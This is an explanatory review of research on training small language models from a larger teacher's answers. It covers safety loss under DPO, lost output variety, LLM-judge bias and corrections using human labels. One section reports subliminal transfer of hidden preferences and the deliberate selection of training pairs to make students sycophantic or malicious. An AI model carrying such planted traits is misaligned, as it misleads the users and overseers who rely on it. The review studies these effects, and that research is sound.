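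Mistaken labels may have done as much damage as the differences in style. In the three worst settings, the student's own answer was always labeled as rejected, and nobody checked the labels. These students had already had safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably sensible refusals, and DPO would have trained them to refuse less. A reward model could have caught such cases. When one chose from a pool that included GPT-4o and the larger open models, the rate was 22%, much closer to the best setting than to the worst.

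### OLMo's loss of safety

DPO's largest failure in Karouzos and colleagues' study also involved safety. On violent requests, the target domain, OLMo scored 48.22% before any training, 95.64% after SFT on the teacher's responses, and then 63.14% after DPO on the teacher's pairs. DPO thus undid about two-thirds of the improvement from SFT, and the share of responses that the moderation classifier flagged rose from about 4% to 37%. OLMo's score on cybercrime requests, the source domain, also fell, from 99.78% to 74.52%.

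The researchers suggest that DPO can overwrite what a model learned about safety during SFT. The findings in *More is Less* suggest how this might happen. Both studies used prompts from the same dataset, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, and nobody checked the labels. OLMo could have lowered its loss by learning to recognize the teacher's long, carefully structured refusals. If some of the rejected references were short refusals, DPO would also have trained it away from those.

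OLMo's scores stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO on the same data. This fits the idea that DPO let the probability of the teacher's refusals fall, since KTO and ORPO both penalize that. But the researchers didn't report these probabilities, so the idea remains untested.

Differences in style can't fully explain the result, because the Llama student, trained with DPO on the same pairs, still scored above 95%. The teacher is also a Llama model, so its refusals may have been closer to what the Llama student would write anyway. The result may also come from one bad training run.

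### Refusals in the student's own words

The video platform Bilibili had a related problem with Index-1.9B, a small chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building safety pairs for DPO. Both used the model's ordinary response to an unsafe request as the rejected answer. The chosen answer was either a refusal written by a person or one the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse.

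The model gave the human-written refusals very low probabilities because they were unlike anything it would normally write. Training on them made it refuse too often and forget other things it had learned. Li and colleagues used the model's own refusals instead, because training on those made it decline unsafe requests without these side effects. They give no figures for the comparison, and they didn't try refusals from a larger model.

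A developer could adapt this approach to a new domain by giving the teacher's safety instructions to the student. The student would write the chosen answers in its own style, and a judge could discard any that didn't follow the instructions. This would remove the teacher's style from the data, but it would work only if the student can already write a good response when given those instructions. An 8-billion-parameter chat model can probably do this for violent requests. The base models that Karouzos and colleagues started from would first need SFT to follow such instructions.

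## What does the student lose or inherit?

After training on the teacher's answers, Llama wrote nearly the same summary of a news article every time. Karouzos and colleagues call this mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's answers. A student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes and stock phrases, and possibly preferences that no reader could find in the text.

### How much variety disappears

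Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For each set of 16 summaries, they calculated three scores, then averaged each score over the articles. They didn't repeat the test with OLMo or in the other domains.

Syntactic diversity measures variety in wording. It is the number of distinct words and phrases of up to five tokens, divided by the number that random draws would produce, so that summary length doesn't distort the score.

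Semantic diversity measures variety in meaning. A separate model turns each summary into a list of numbers, $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

$$D_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \text{average of } \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

over all 120 pairs that 16 summaries can form. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so 16 copies of one summary would score 0.

For logical diversity, another model reads pairs of sentences, $a$ and $b$, from the summaries. It estimates the probability that one implies the other, $p_{\text{ent}}$, and the probability that they contradict each other, $p_{\text{con}}$:

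$$D_{\text{log}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{ent}}(a, b) - p_{\text{con}}(a, b)\big]$$

A score of 1 means that implication and contradiction balance out, and a lower score means more agreement.

| Llama's training | Syntactic | Semantic | Logical | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 36.07 |
| SFT on news highlights | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 54.90 |
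| SFT on both | 0.87 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 57.31 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on Reddit pairs | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 68.50 |
| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 83.37 |
| The same, then DPO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 78.50 |
| The same, then KTO | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 83.01 |
| The same, then ORPO | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 82.38 |
| The same, then PPO | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 61.42 |
| The same, then GRPO | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 80.19 |

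SFT on the teacher's summaries reduced semantic diversity to 0.07 before any preference training, so DPO could lower it very little further. DPO did reduce diversity when Llama trained only on Reddit data, from 0.46 to 0.24.

The same team found a similar pattern in Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures output diversity on 15 tasks, including CNN/DailyMail. The Think version, which learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT and only another 4 points during DPO.

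One likely reason is that many editors wrote the news highlights. A student can't predict which facts an editor will pick, so it learns to spread its probability over several choices. The teacher writes more consistently, which makes its next word much easier to predict.

The teacher's sampling settings probably add to the loss of diversity, since they favor its most probable words and rule out the least probable ones. A student that copied the teacher's text perfectly would never write the excluded words, even at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues don't report how diverse the teacher's answers were, so it's unclear how much of the sameness came from the teacher and how much the student added.

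Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping. The student with the highest semantic diversity, 0.46, won only 36% of its comparisons, and summaries that miss the point in different ways also count as diverse. The 0.30 from SFT on news highlights is a fairer baseline. In the Olmo study, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of variety among correct answers from the loss that came from making fewer mistakes. Lost variety among correct answers made up 83% of the total on a test of following formatting instructions and 38% on a set of short programming problems. Nobody has done this for summaries, where correctness is harder to check.

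### Sameness within an article and across articles

All three scores compare summaries of the same article. Someone who reads one summary per article loses nothing if the other 15 would have been nearly identical. The loss of variety matters to a developer who generates several summaries and keeps the best, because near-copies leave little to choose from. It also matters for methods such as GRPO that learn by comparing several answers to one prompt. *PRISM* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning stalls when a model's attempts are all variants of one solution.

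Another problem is that summaries of unrelated articles follow the same pattern. The three scores can't detect this, though a regular reader of a news site would notice it. Karouzos and colleagues checked for it by searching for stock phrases. After DPO on the teacher's pairs, Llama began its summaries of a piece on food fads, a Greek travel article and a football column with "The article discusses". The student trained on Reddit data began its summary of the food piece with "Some of the latest food fads are worth a try, others are bonkers".

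The student uses this stock phrasing in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5% and far above the 0.2% in the human highlights. DPO apparently didn't exaggerate this habit, though it may have exaggerated others. In the delta learning experiment, it did exaggerate the use of section headings.

About 90% of the student's summaries don't contain the phrasing, so Karouzos and colleagues go too far in saying that the student maps unrelated articles onto a single template. But they searched for exact wording, so they would have missed a variant such as "This piece explores". Students also copy patterns that a search for phrases would miss. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep their teacher's typical sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, which can help identify the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*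 (2026) found the same in a group of students that included Llama-3.1-8B.

The judge behind the win rates can't notice any of this, because it sees one article at a time.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

Training on the teacher's summaries lowered logical diversity from about 1.1 to 0.9. Karouzos and colleagues consider this drop desirable for summaries, as a sign that the student retrieves facts consistently, but they didn't measure factual accuracy.

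A high score is a bad sign, because when two summaries of an article contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But a low score doesn't show that the summaries are right. If a student gave the same invented cause of death in all 16 summaries of the cruise ship article, the summaries would agree. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors. It tests for them by drawing 15 more answers to a question that a model got wrong and checking whether they all repeat the mistake.

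Nearly identical summaries tend to imply one another whatever they contain, so the drop in logical diversity may simply reflect the drop in semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues support their view by citing earlier work on pruned models (models with some weights removed). That work linked fewer invented facts to greater overlap with the source document. Logical diversity, however, compares the summaries with one another, not with the article.

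Other studies have measured accuracy after training on a teacher's text, with mixed results:

- In legal summarization, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that students of every size left out fewer important points. Factual errors rose in the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, but fell in larger ones. With one teacher the improvement began somewhere between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and with the other between 1.7 and 4 billion.
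- *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student of about the same small size to summarize articles. It learned to be specific like its teacher but not to be faithful, and it invented details when the article was short.
- Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students hallucinated more. They also memorized more of the original data, even though they had never seen it directly.

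The first result is encouraging for students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but none of these studies used preference pairs. A student can learn more of the teacher's uncertainty by training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on finished text. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) used this approach and reduced hallucination in most cases on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, compared with ordinary SFT. The method for new domains uses only the finished text, which doesn't show where the teacher was unsure.

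### Traits that readers can't see

Filtering the teacher's text for mistakes may not remove everything the student could inherit. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studies it further. A teacher model receives the instruction "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists, without the instruction, often names the owl as its favorite animal.

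The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Karouzos and colleagues used LoRA, whose rank sets how many independent directions each part of the model can change in. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they used LoRA at rank 1, but only 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly under both methods.

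Feng and colleagues' results correct the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that full training removes the effect. Nief's team also showed that the effect can be fragile. One student answered "wolf" about 50% of the time when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt, not far above the 9% before training.

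Preference pairs can carry a hidden trait too. Feng and colleagues had a small OLMo model answer 125,000 questions twice, once with an instruction to love owls and once without. They always marked the answer written with the instruction as chosen, so the label depended only on the source. They removed pairs with any detectable reference to owls, then scored the rest by how well the owl instruction explained the choice. DPO on the highest-scoring pairs led another copy of the model to write owls into its short stories, while a random set of 4,000 pairs had almost no effect. When answers from one source are always chosen, DPO can evidently learn a difference between the sources that a filter has missed.

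Labels alone can also transmit a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the number lists and a judge model that preferred cats choose among them. They trained one student on the judge's labels and another on the same labels reversed. The two students' preferences for cats differed about 11 times as much after DPO as after SFT. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect in GRPO, where the student learned only from a judge's scores. They established the effect in 17 of 48 experiments. It was small, with a moderate shift changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%.

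The method for new domains doesn't use a judge, so a judge's hidden preferences can't affect the labels. Adding one to catch bad labels introduces some of this risk, though it is probably small if the judge and student are different models. Magistrali and colleagues used the same model for both, while Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family.

Of the conditions that strengthen transmission, the most important one is missing from Karouzos and colleagues' experiments:

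| Condition | Their setup |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student share a base model | No |
| LoRA with a low rank | Yes, rank 16 |
| Many different examples | Yes, up to 861,339 news pairs |
| A moderately high $\beta$ in DPO (0.16 transferred more than 0.04) | 0.1 |
| A teacher with an unusual preference | Unknown |

The teacher and one of the students are both Llama models, but they don't share starting weights. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher, and the student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1.

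A teacher's preference passes between model families more easily through ordinary language. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to reveal its preference. Students from other families still acquire the preference, probably because the filters miss subtle hints. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism used words such as "grace" or "reverence". Students named Catholicism about half as often when their training data had passed a stricter filter.

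News summaries can carry far more of these hints than lists of numbers can. For example, a teacher that often leaves out one side's reply to an accusation would teach the student to do the same, though each summary could look fine by itself. Karouzos and colleagues warn that the student will inherit the teacher's biases, but didn't test for any. Feng and colleagues recommend asking a student directly about a suspected preference and also giving it unrelated tasks, such as writing a short story, because direct questions alone can miss most of the effect.

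Deliberate selection is a greater danger. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from a public dataset of 740,000 to make students more sycophantic or malicious, and the effect carried over to different models. Keeping every pair, as Karouzos and colleagues did, rules this out, but a developer who downloads a filtered dataset can't be sure how the pairs were chosen.

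### What might restore the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues recommend SFT on mixed source and target data when variety matters. This method kept semantic diversity at 0.31, but its win rate was 26 points lower than that of SFT on the teacher's summaries. It also replaces the teacher's answers instead of making them more varied. Nobody has tested a mixture of teacher summaries and human highlights, though Karouzos and colleagues suggest studying hybrid data.

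Karouzos and colleagues got the best combination of diversity and win rate from GRPO, which raised semantic diversity from 0.07 to 0.25 on the teacher's data and lowered the win rate by only 3 points. They say online training preserves diversity, partly because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But here the starting model had already collapsed, so the penalty should have worked against any recovery. On Reddit data, GRPO lowered semantic diversity from 0.46 to 0.35 and PPO lowered it to 0.21, so online training doesn't always preserve diversity. PPO's recovery on the teacher's data is weaker evidence because its win rate fell by 22 points and some of the new variety may be bad summaries. GRPO also lowered Llama's win rate sharply on cooking questions, where nobody measured diversity.

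Using several teachers could plausibly preserve more diversity, but that is untested with this method. In the Olmo study, the Instruct version started from the collapsed Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. After SFT, its semantic diversity was 38% below the base model's, compared with 62% for Think. DPO then lowered it by another 23 points, and Instruct finished with slightly less diversity than Think. The two datasets also differed in much more than the number of teachers.

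A developer can also change how a model samples its answers. In Verbalized Sampling (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists several answers with a probability for each, and the developer draws one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The listing may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with asking for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions, asking for probabilities as well raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage at 100 answers from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

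Nobody has tried Verbalized Sampling on a student trained by this method. It may not work there, because a base model that has only learned to summarize may not follow an instruction to list five summaries with probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo study that changes made after training can't restore the lost variety on their own, but their direct evidence comes from one such change, switching off the Think model's reasoning, which didn't restore variety.

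Applying these techniques to the teacher may be more useful, because the training data would then include the variety. The teacher could list three different summaries of each article in one response, or write them separately at a higher temperature. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains for variety more directly, using special tokens that each produce a different kind of answer. These approaches are also untested with a teacher's preference pairs.

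The stock phrase should be easier to fix. The student used it about as often as the teacher did, so removing it from the teacher's summaries would probably remove most of it from the student's. A developer could tell the teacher not to write "The article discusses", or delete the roughly 10% of pairs that contain the pattern. Llama did about as well on news with a tenth of the data, so deleting those pairs should do little harm.

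## How can anyone tell that it worked without human labels?

Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-5 nano both to check the training pairs and to score the trained student models. If GPT-5 nano is biased toward the teacher's writing style, both results will be inflated, and neither can be used to detect the bias.

The Bradley-Terry model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people would prefer a student's news summaries to the highlights 65% of the time, and the judge adds a one-point bonus for the teacher's style. The judge would then prefer the student's summaries 83% of the time, which is the score Llama got after SFT on the teacher's answers. The same bonus would raise the rate for the teacher's own summaries from a true 91% to the 96.5% found in the pair check. The two results would appear to support each other, even though the student had improved much less than its score suggested.

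### Do judges favor related models?

The one-point bonus is hypothetical, but some judges do favor students trained on text from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used SFT to train Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B students on each set of answers, and then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

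Their leakage score compares two judges, A and B, that each have a student:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA} - \bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

$W_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and $\bar{W}_A$ is that student's average win rate across the two judges. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, each student's average win rate is 50%, and the leakage is 20%.

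| Teachers, also used as judges | Leakage, Mistral students | Leakage, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The last row is the closest to Karouzos and colleagues' setup, since Llama-3.3-70B was their teacher and GPT-5 nano comes from the same company as GPT-4o. The near-zero scores are somewhat reassuring, but leakage would also be close to zero if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were biased toward the same style and therefore gave similar verdicts. Only a comparison with people's judgments could distinguish a shared bias from no bias.

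Leakage was greater when the teacher and judge were more closely related. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, it was 23.6% when the same models were the judges, 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and 2.8% when the judges came from older series. It was about 20% when the teacher was a Mistral model that had been trained on the judge's answers. A developer can't easily rule out such an indirect link, because most companies don't disclose their models' training data.

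Leakage was much lower after DPO (5.2%) than after SFT (23.6%). But in the DPO test, the related models chose between the two answers in each pair and didn't write the training text. A student in the new-domain method trains on the teacher's text in both stages, so the SFT figure is probably the better guide.

The judges were poor at identifying their own students' answers, so their bias toward those answers doesn't seem to have come from recognizing them. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher, out of three, 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

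They also tested GPT-4 on pairs that people had already judged, where one answer came from a related student such as Vicuna. GPT-4 erred in the student's favor 17.8 percentage points more often than against it. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help, but calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

A cheaper check is to score the students again with a judge from another company. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They trained one model entirely on labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 and another on a mixture with only 20% of its labels from Haiku. The first model led by 9.8 points when Haiku judged, but by only 5.2 when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training. Another of their methods gained 4.3 points by Haiku's scores and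 lost 0.6 by Luna's.

### What agreement with volunteers shows

Karouzos and colleagues' check against human volunteers covered both cooking and engineering answers. In each domain, three volunteers judged 60 pairs, each comparing a trained model's answer with the reference. The pairs were spread across the different kinds of training. The calculations leave out ties.

| | Engineering | Cooking |
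|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with each volunteer | 78%, 73%, 62% | 75%, 80%, 62% |
| Kappa for the same comparisons | 0.55, 0.23, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
| Volunteers' average agreement with one another | 69% | 77% |
| Kappa among the volunteers | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each chose at random but picked each option at their usual rate. If both raters favor the trained model's answer five times out of six, they will agree on about 72% of pairs by chance. This is why the cooking volunteer with the highest agreement, 80%, can have a kappa of only 0.30, while another with 75% agreement has 0.48.

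As Karouzos and colleagues say, the judge agrees with the volunteers about as well as the volunteers agree with one another. But that is a low standard, because the kappas among the volunteers were 0.25 and 0.30. The volunteers also had no expertise in either subject, so they could have missed the same mistakes as the judge.

Agreement rates also don't show which answers the judge favors when it disagrees with people. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 25 of 100 pairs. The disagreements barely affect the student's win rate if they split almost evenly, but the win rate is 25 points too high if the judge sides with the student in all 25. Karouzos and colleagues don't report which way the disagreements went, or whether the volunteers also preferred the teacher-trained students.

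The teacher method made its largest gains on news, but for news the paper cites only earlier studies that compared people's judgments of summaries with those of a different judge, GPT-4.

### A judge with a cooking standard

Karouzos and colleagues scored Llama's answers again with their second cooking prompt, which asks for a professional culinary tone as well as helpfulness.

| Llama's training | Ordinary judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
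|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering replies | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| SFT on cooking replies | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
| SFT on the teacher's cooking answers | 76.04 | 77.60 | +1.56 |
| SFT and DPO on engineering data | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's data | 75.52 | 79.00 | +3.48 |

For DPO, the teacher-trained student's lead over the one trained on engineering data grew from 14 to 21 points. This is evidence that the lead doesn't depend on the judge ignoring tone. Karouzos and colleagues go further and say it confirms "genuine domain calibration".

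The second row gives a reason to doubt that. A student trained on the cooking forum's own replies lost 3.49 points, about as much as the students trained on engineering. If the new prompt measured what the forum's members value, this student's score shouldn't have dropped. Polished text from a large model may fit the prompt's description of a professional cook better than a forum reply does.

A researcher could test this with the cooking dataset, which includes people's choices between pairs of forum replies, by checking which version of the judge agrees with those choices more often. This would test the judge only on text written by people, but on many more pairs than the volunteers saw.

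### Could the gain on cooking come from length?

The cooking and engineering questions come from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset where Lee and colleagues found no meaningful gain over SFT after correcting for length.

To make this kind of correction, they fit a curve to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\left(c + k\,\frac{\text{length of A}}{\text{length of B}}\right)$$

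The number $k$ measures how much raters favor longer answers, and $c$ covers everything else. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length, $\sigma(c + k)$. Lee and colleagues note that this works only if the curve describes the effect of length correctly. The method can also overcorrect, since longer answers sometimes win by containing more useful information.

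The null result shows that an apparent improvement on these forum questions can disappear after controlling for length. It doesn't contradict the gain on cooking, because RLAIF in that study used AI preferences between answers, while the teacher method also gives the student new answers to imitate. Nearly all of Llama's improvement on cooking came from SFT on those answers.

Karouzos and colleagues made no such correction. They limited the students' cooking answers to 128 tokens, but an answer can stay under that limit and still be much longer than the reference. In the turkey example, the reference has 25 words and the teacher-trained student's answer has 96. The limit may not have applied everywhere, since the answer from the student trained with DPO on engineering data has about 180 words, which is well over 128 tokens.

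That long answer also suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, because the engineering-trained students had lower win rates than the teacher-trained ones, but it is only one example. Anyone with the judge's verdicts and the answers' lengths could fit Lee and colleagues' curve without collecting new labels.

### How many human comparisons are enough?

A developer can avoid many of these problems by having people who know the domain compare a small sample of answers, without telling them which model wrote which. For $n$ randomly chosen prompts and an observed win rate $p$, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

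$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $p$ is 50%.

| Comparisons | Largest margin of error | Lowest win rate that is clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 points | 63% |
| 96 | 10 points | 60% |
| 385 | 5 points | 55% |

Having three people judge the same 60 pairs makes each verdict more reliable, but it doesn't give the precision of 180 different pairs.

The most useful comparison is between the teacher-trained student and the best student trained without a teacher. Based on the judge's scores, the teacher-trained Llama should win about 70% of these comparisons on news and 62% on cooking. If people chose it at the same rates, 60 comparisons would be enough to confirm its lead on news and 96 on cooking. Confirming OLMo's lead would take several hundred comparisons on news, where its estimated win rate is 56%, and about 2,400 on cooking, where it is 52%.

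At Lambert's rough price of one to ten dollars for each human preference, 385 comparisons would cost about $400 to $4,000.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

The human sample can also be used to correct the judge's score on the full test set, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge prefers the student on 83% of all test articles. On a sample of 200 of these articles, the judge prefers the student 85% of the time and people prefer it 72% of the time. The judge's figure is 13 points too high on the sample, so the corrected win rate for the full set is 83 − 13 = 70%.

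The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the people disagree on 25% of the sampled articles, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 6.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the 200 human choices alone. Giving the judge's verdicts about 40% of their full weight reduces the margin to 5.9, so thousands of AI verdicts add only as much information as about 20 more human choices. If the judge and the people disagreed on 15% of the articles, with the same 13-point bias, the margin would be 5.1 points even with the verdicts at full weight.

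### Training on AI and human labels together

Adding human preferences to the AI labels may not help a developer who has collected some. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for Reddit summaries, and the resulting student beat the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a student trained using human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and raters liked the two students equally.

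In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues describe AI labels as a stand-in for human choices and ask how the stand-in's bias affects training. They point to the work of Xia and colleagues, who subtract an estimate of that bias from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AI}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs with AI labels, and $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on one of the $n$ pairs that have both kinds of label. The bracket is zero when the two labels agree; otherwise, the correction replaces the AI label's effect with the human label's. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences between the answers people judged and those the AI judged.

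Xia and colleagues tested this on summaries with a small judge they had deliberately biased toward longer text. The judge agreed only 63% of the time with the trusted labels, which came from Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of people. The table shows win rates against the reference summaries for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and for the corrected version.

| Share of trusted labels | Mixed, judged by Haiku | Corrected, judged by Haiku | Mixed, judged by Luna | Corrected, judged by Luna |
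|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.10 | 69.50 | 69.48 | 69.89 |
| 10% | 67.87 | 73.35 | 70.30 | 72.50 |
| 20% | 71.81 | 74.59 | 71.94 | 74.10 |
| 30% | 72.49 | 76.25 | 72.86 | 74.80 |

Judged by Luna, the outside model, every row gained about 2 points except the first, whose gain of 0.4 is too small to distinguish from chance. Even that row used about 740 trusted labels, nearly twice as many as an audit of 385 comparisons would provide.

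The same formula could work with labels by source, where the AI label always marks the teacher's answer as the winner. People would check a sample of the pairs, and wherever they preferred the reference, the correction would push the student toward it. Nobody has tested this, and the corrections could be noisy because, with 28,700 teacher pairs and 385 human checks, each human check would count about 75 times as much as a teacher pair.

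Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, deal with this noise by accepting some bias. They prove that when a correction removes all bias, the small human sample usually leaves a minimum amount of noise in each training step, which more AI labels can't reduce. Their method gives the correction a strength $a$ between 0 and 1, where 1 removes all the bias. With a very large number of AI labels, the best value is

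$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

$B$ is the size of the AI labeler's bias, measured by its effect on the training step, and $S/n$ is the noise that remains after a full correction with $n$ human labels. If $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal, the best correction strength is 0.5, and the expected squared error is half that of a full correction. The method makes little use of the human sample when the AI labels are nearly unbiased and applies almost the full correction when they are badly biased.

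A developer doesn't know $B$ or $S$ in advance, so the method adjusts the strength during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it did better than earlier correction methods for reward models, DPO and GRPO when trusted labels were scarce. Their largest experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The DPO experiment used UltraFeedback, so its trusted labels probably came from GPT-4.
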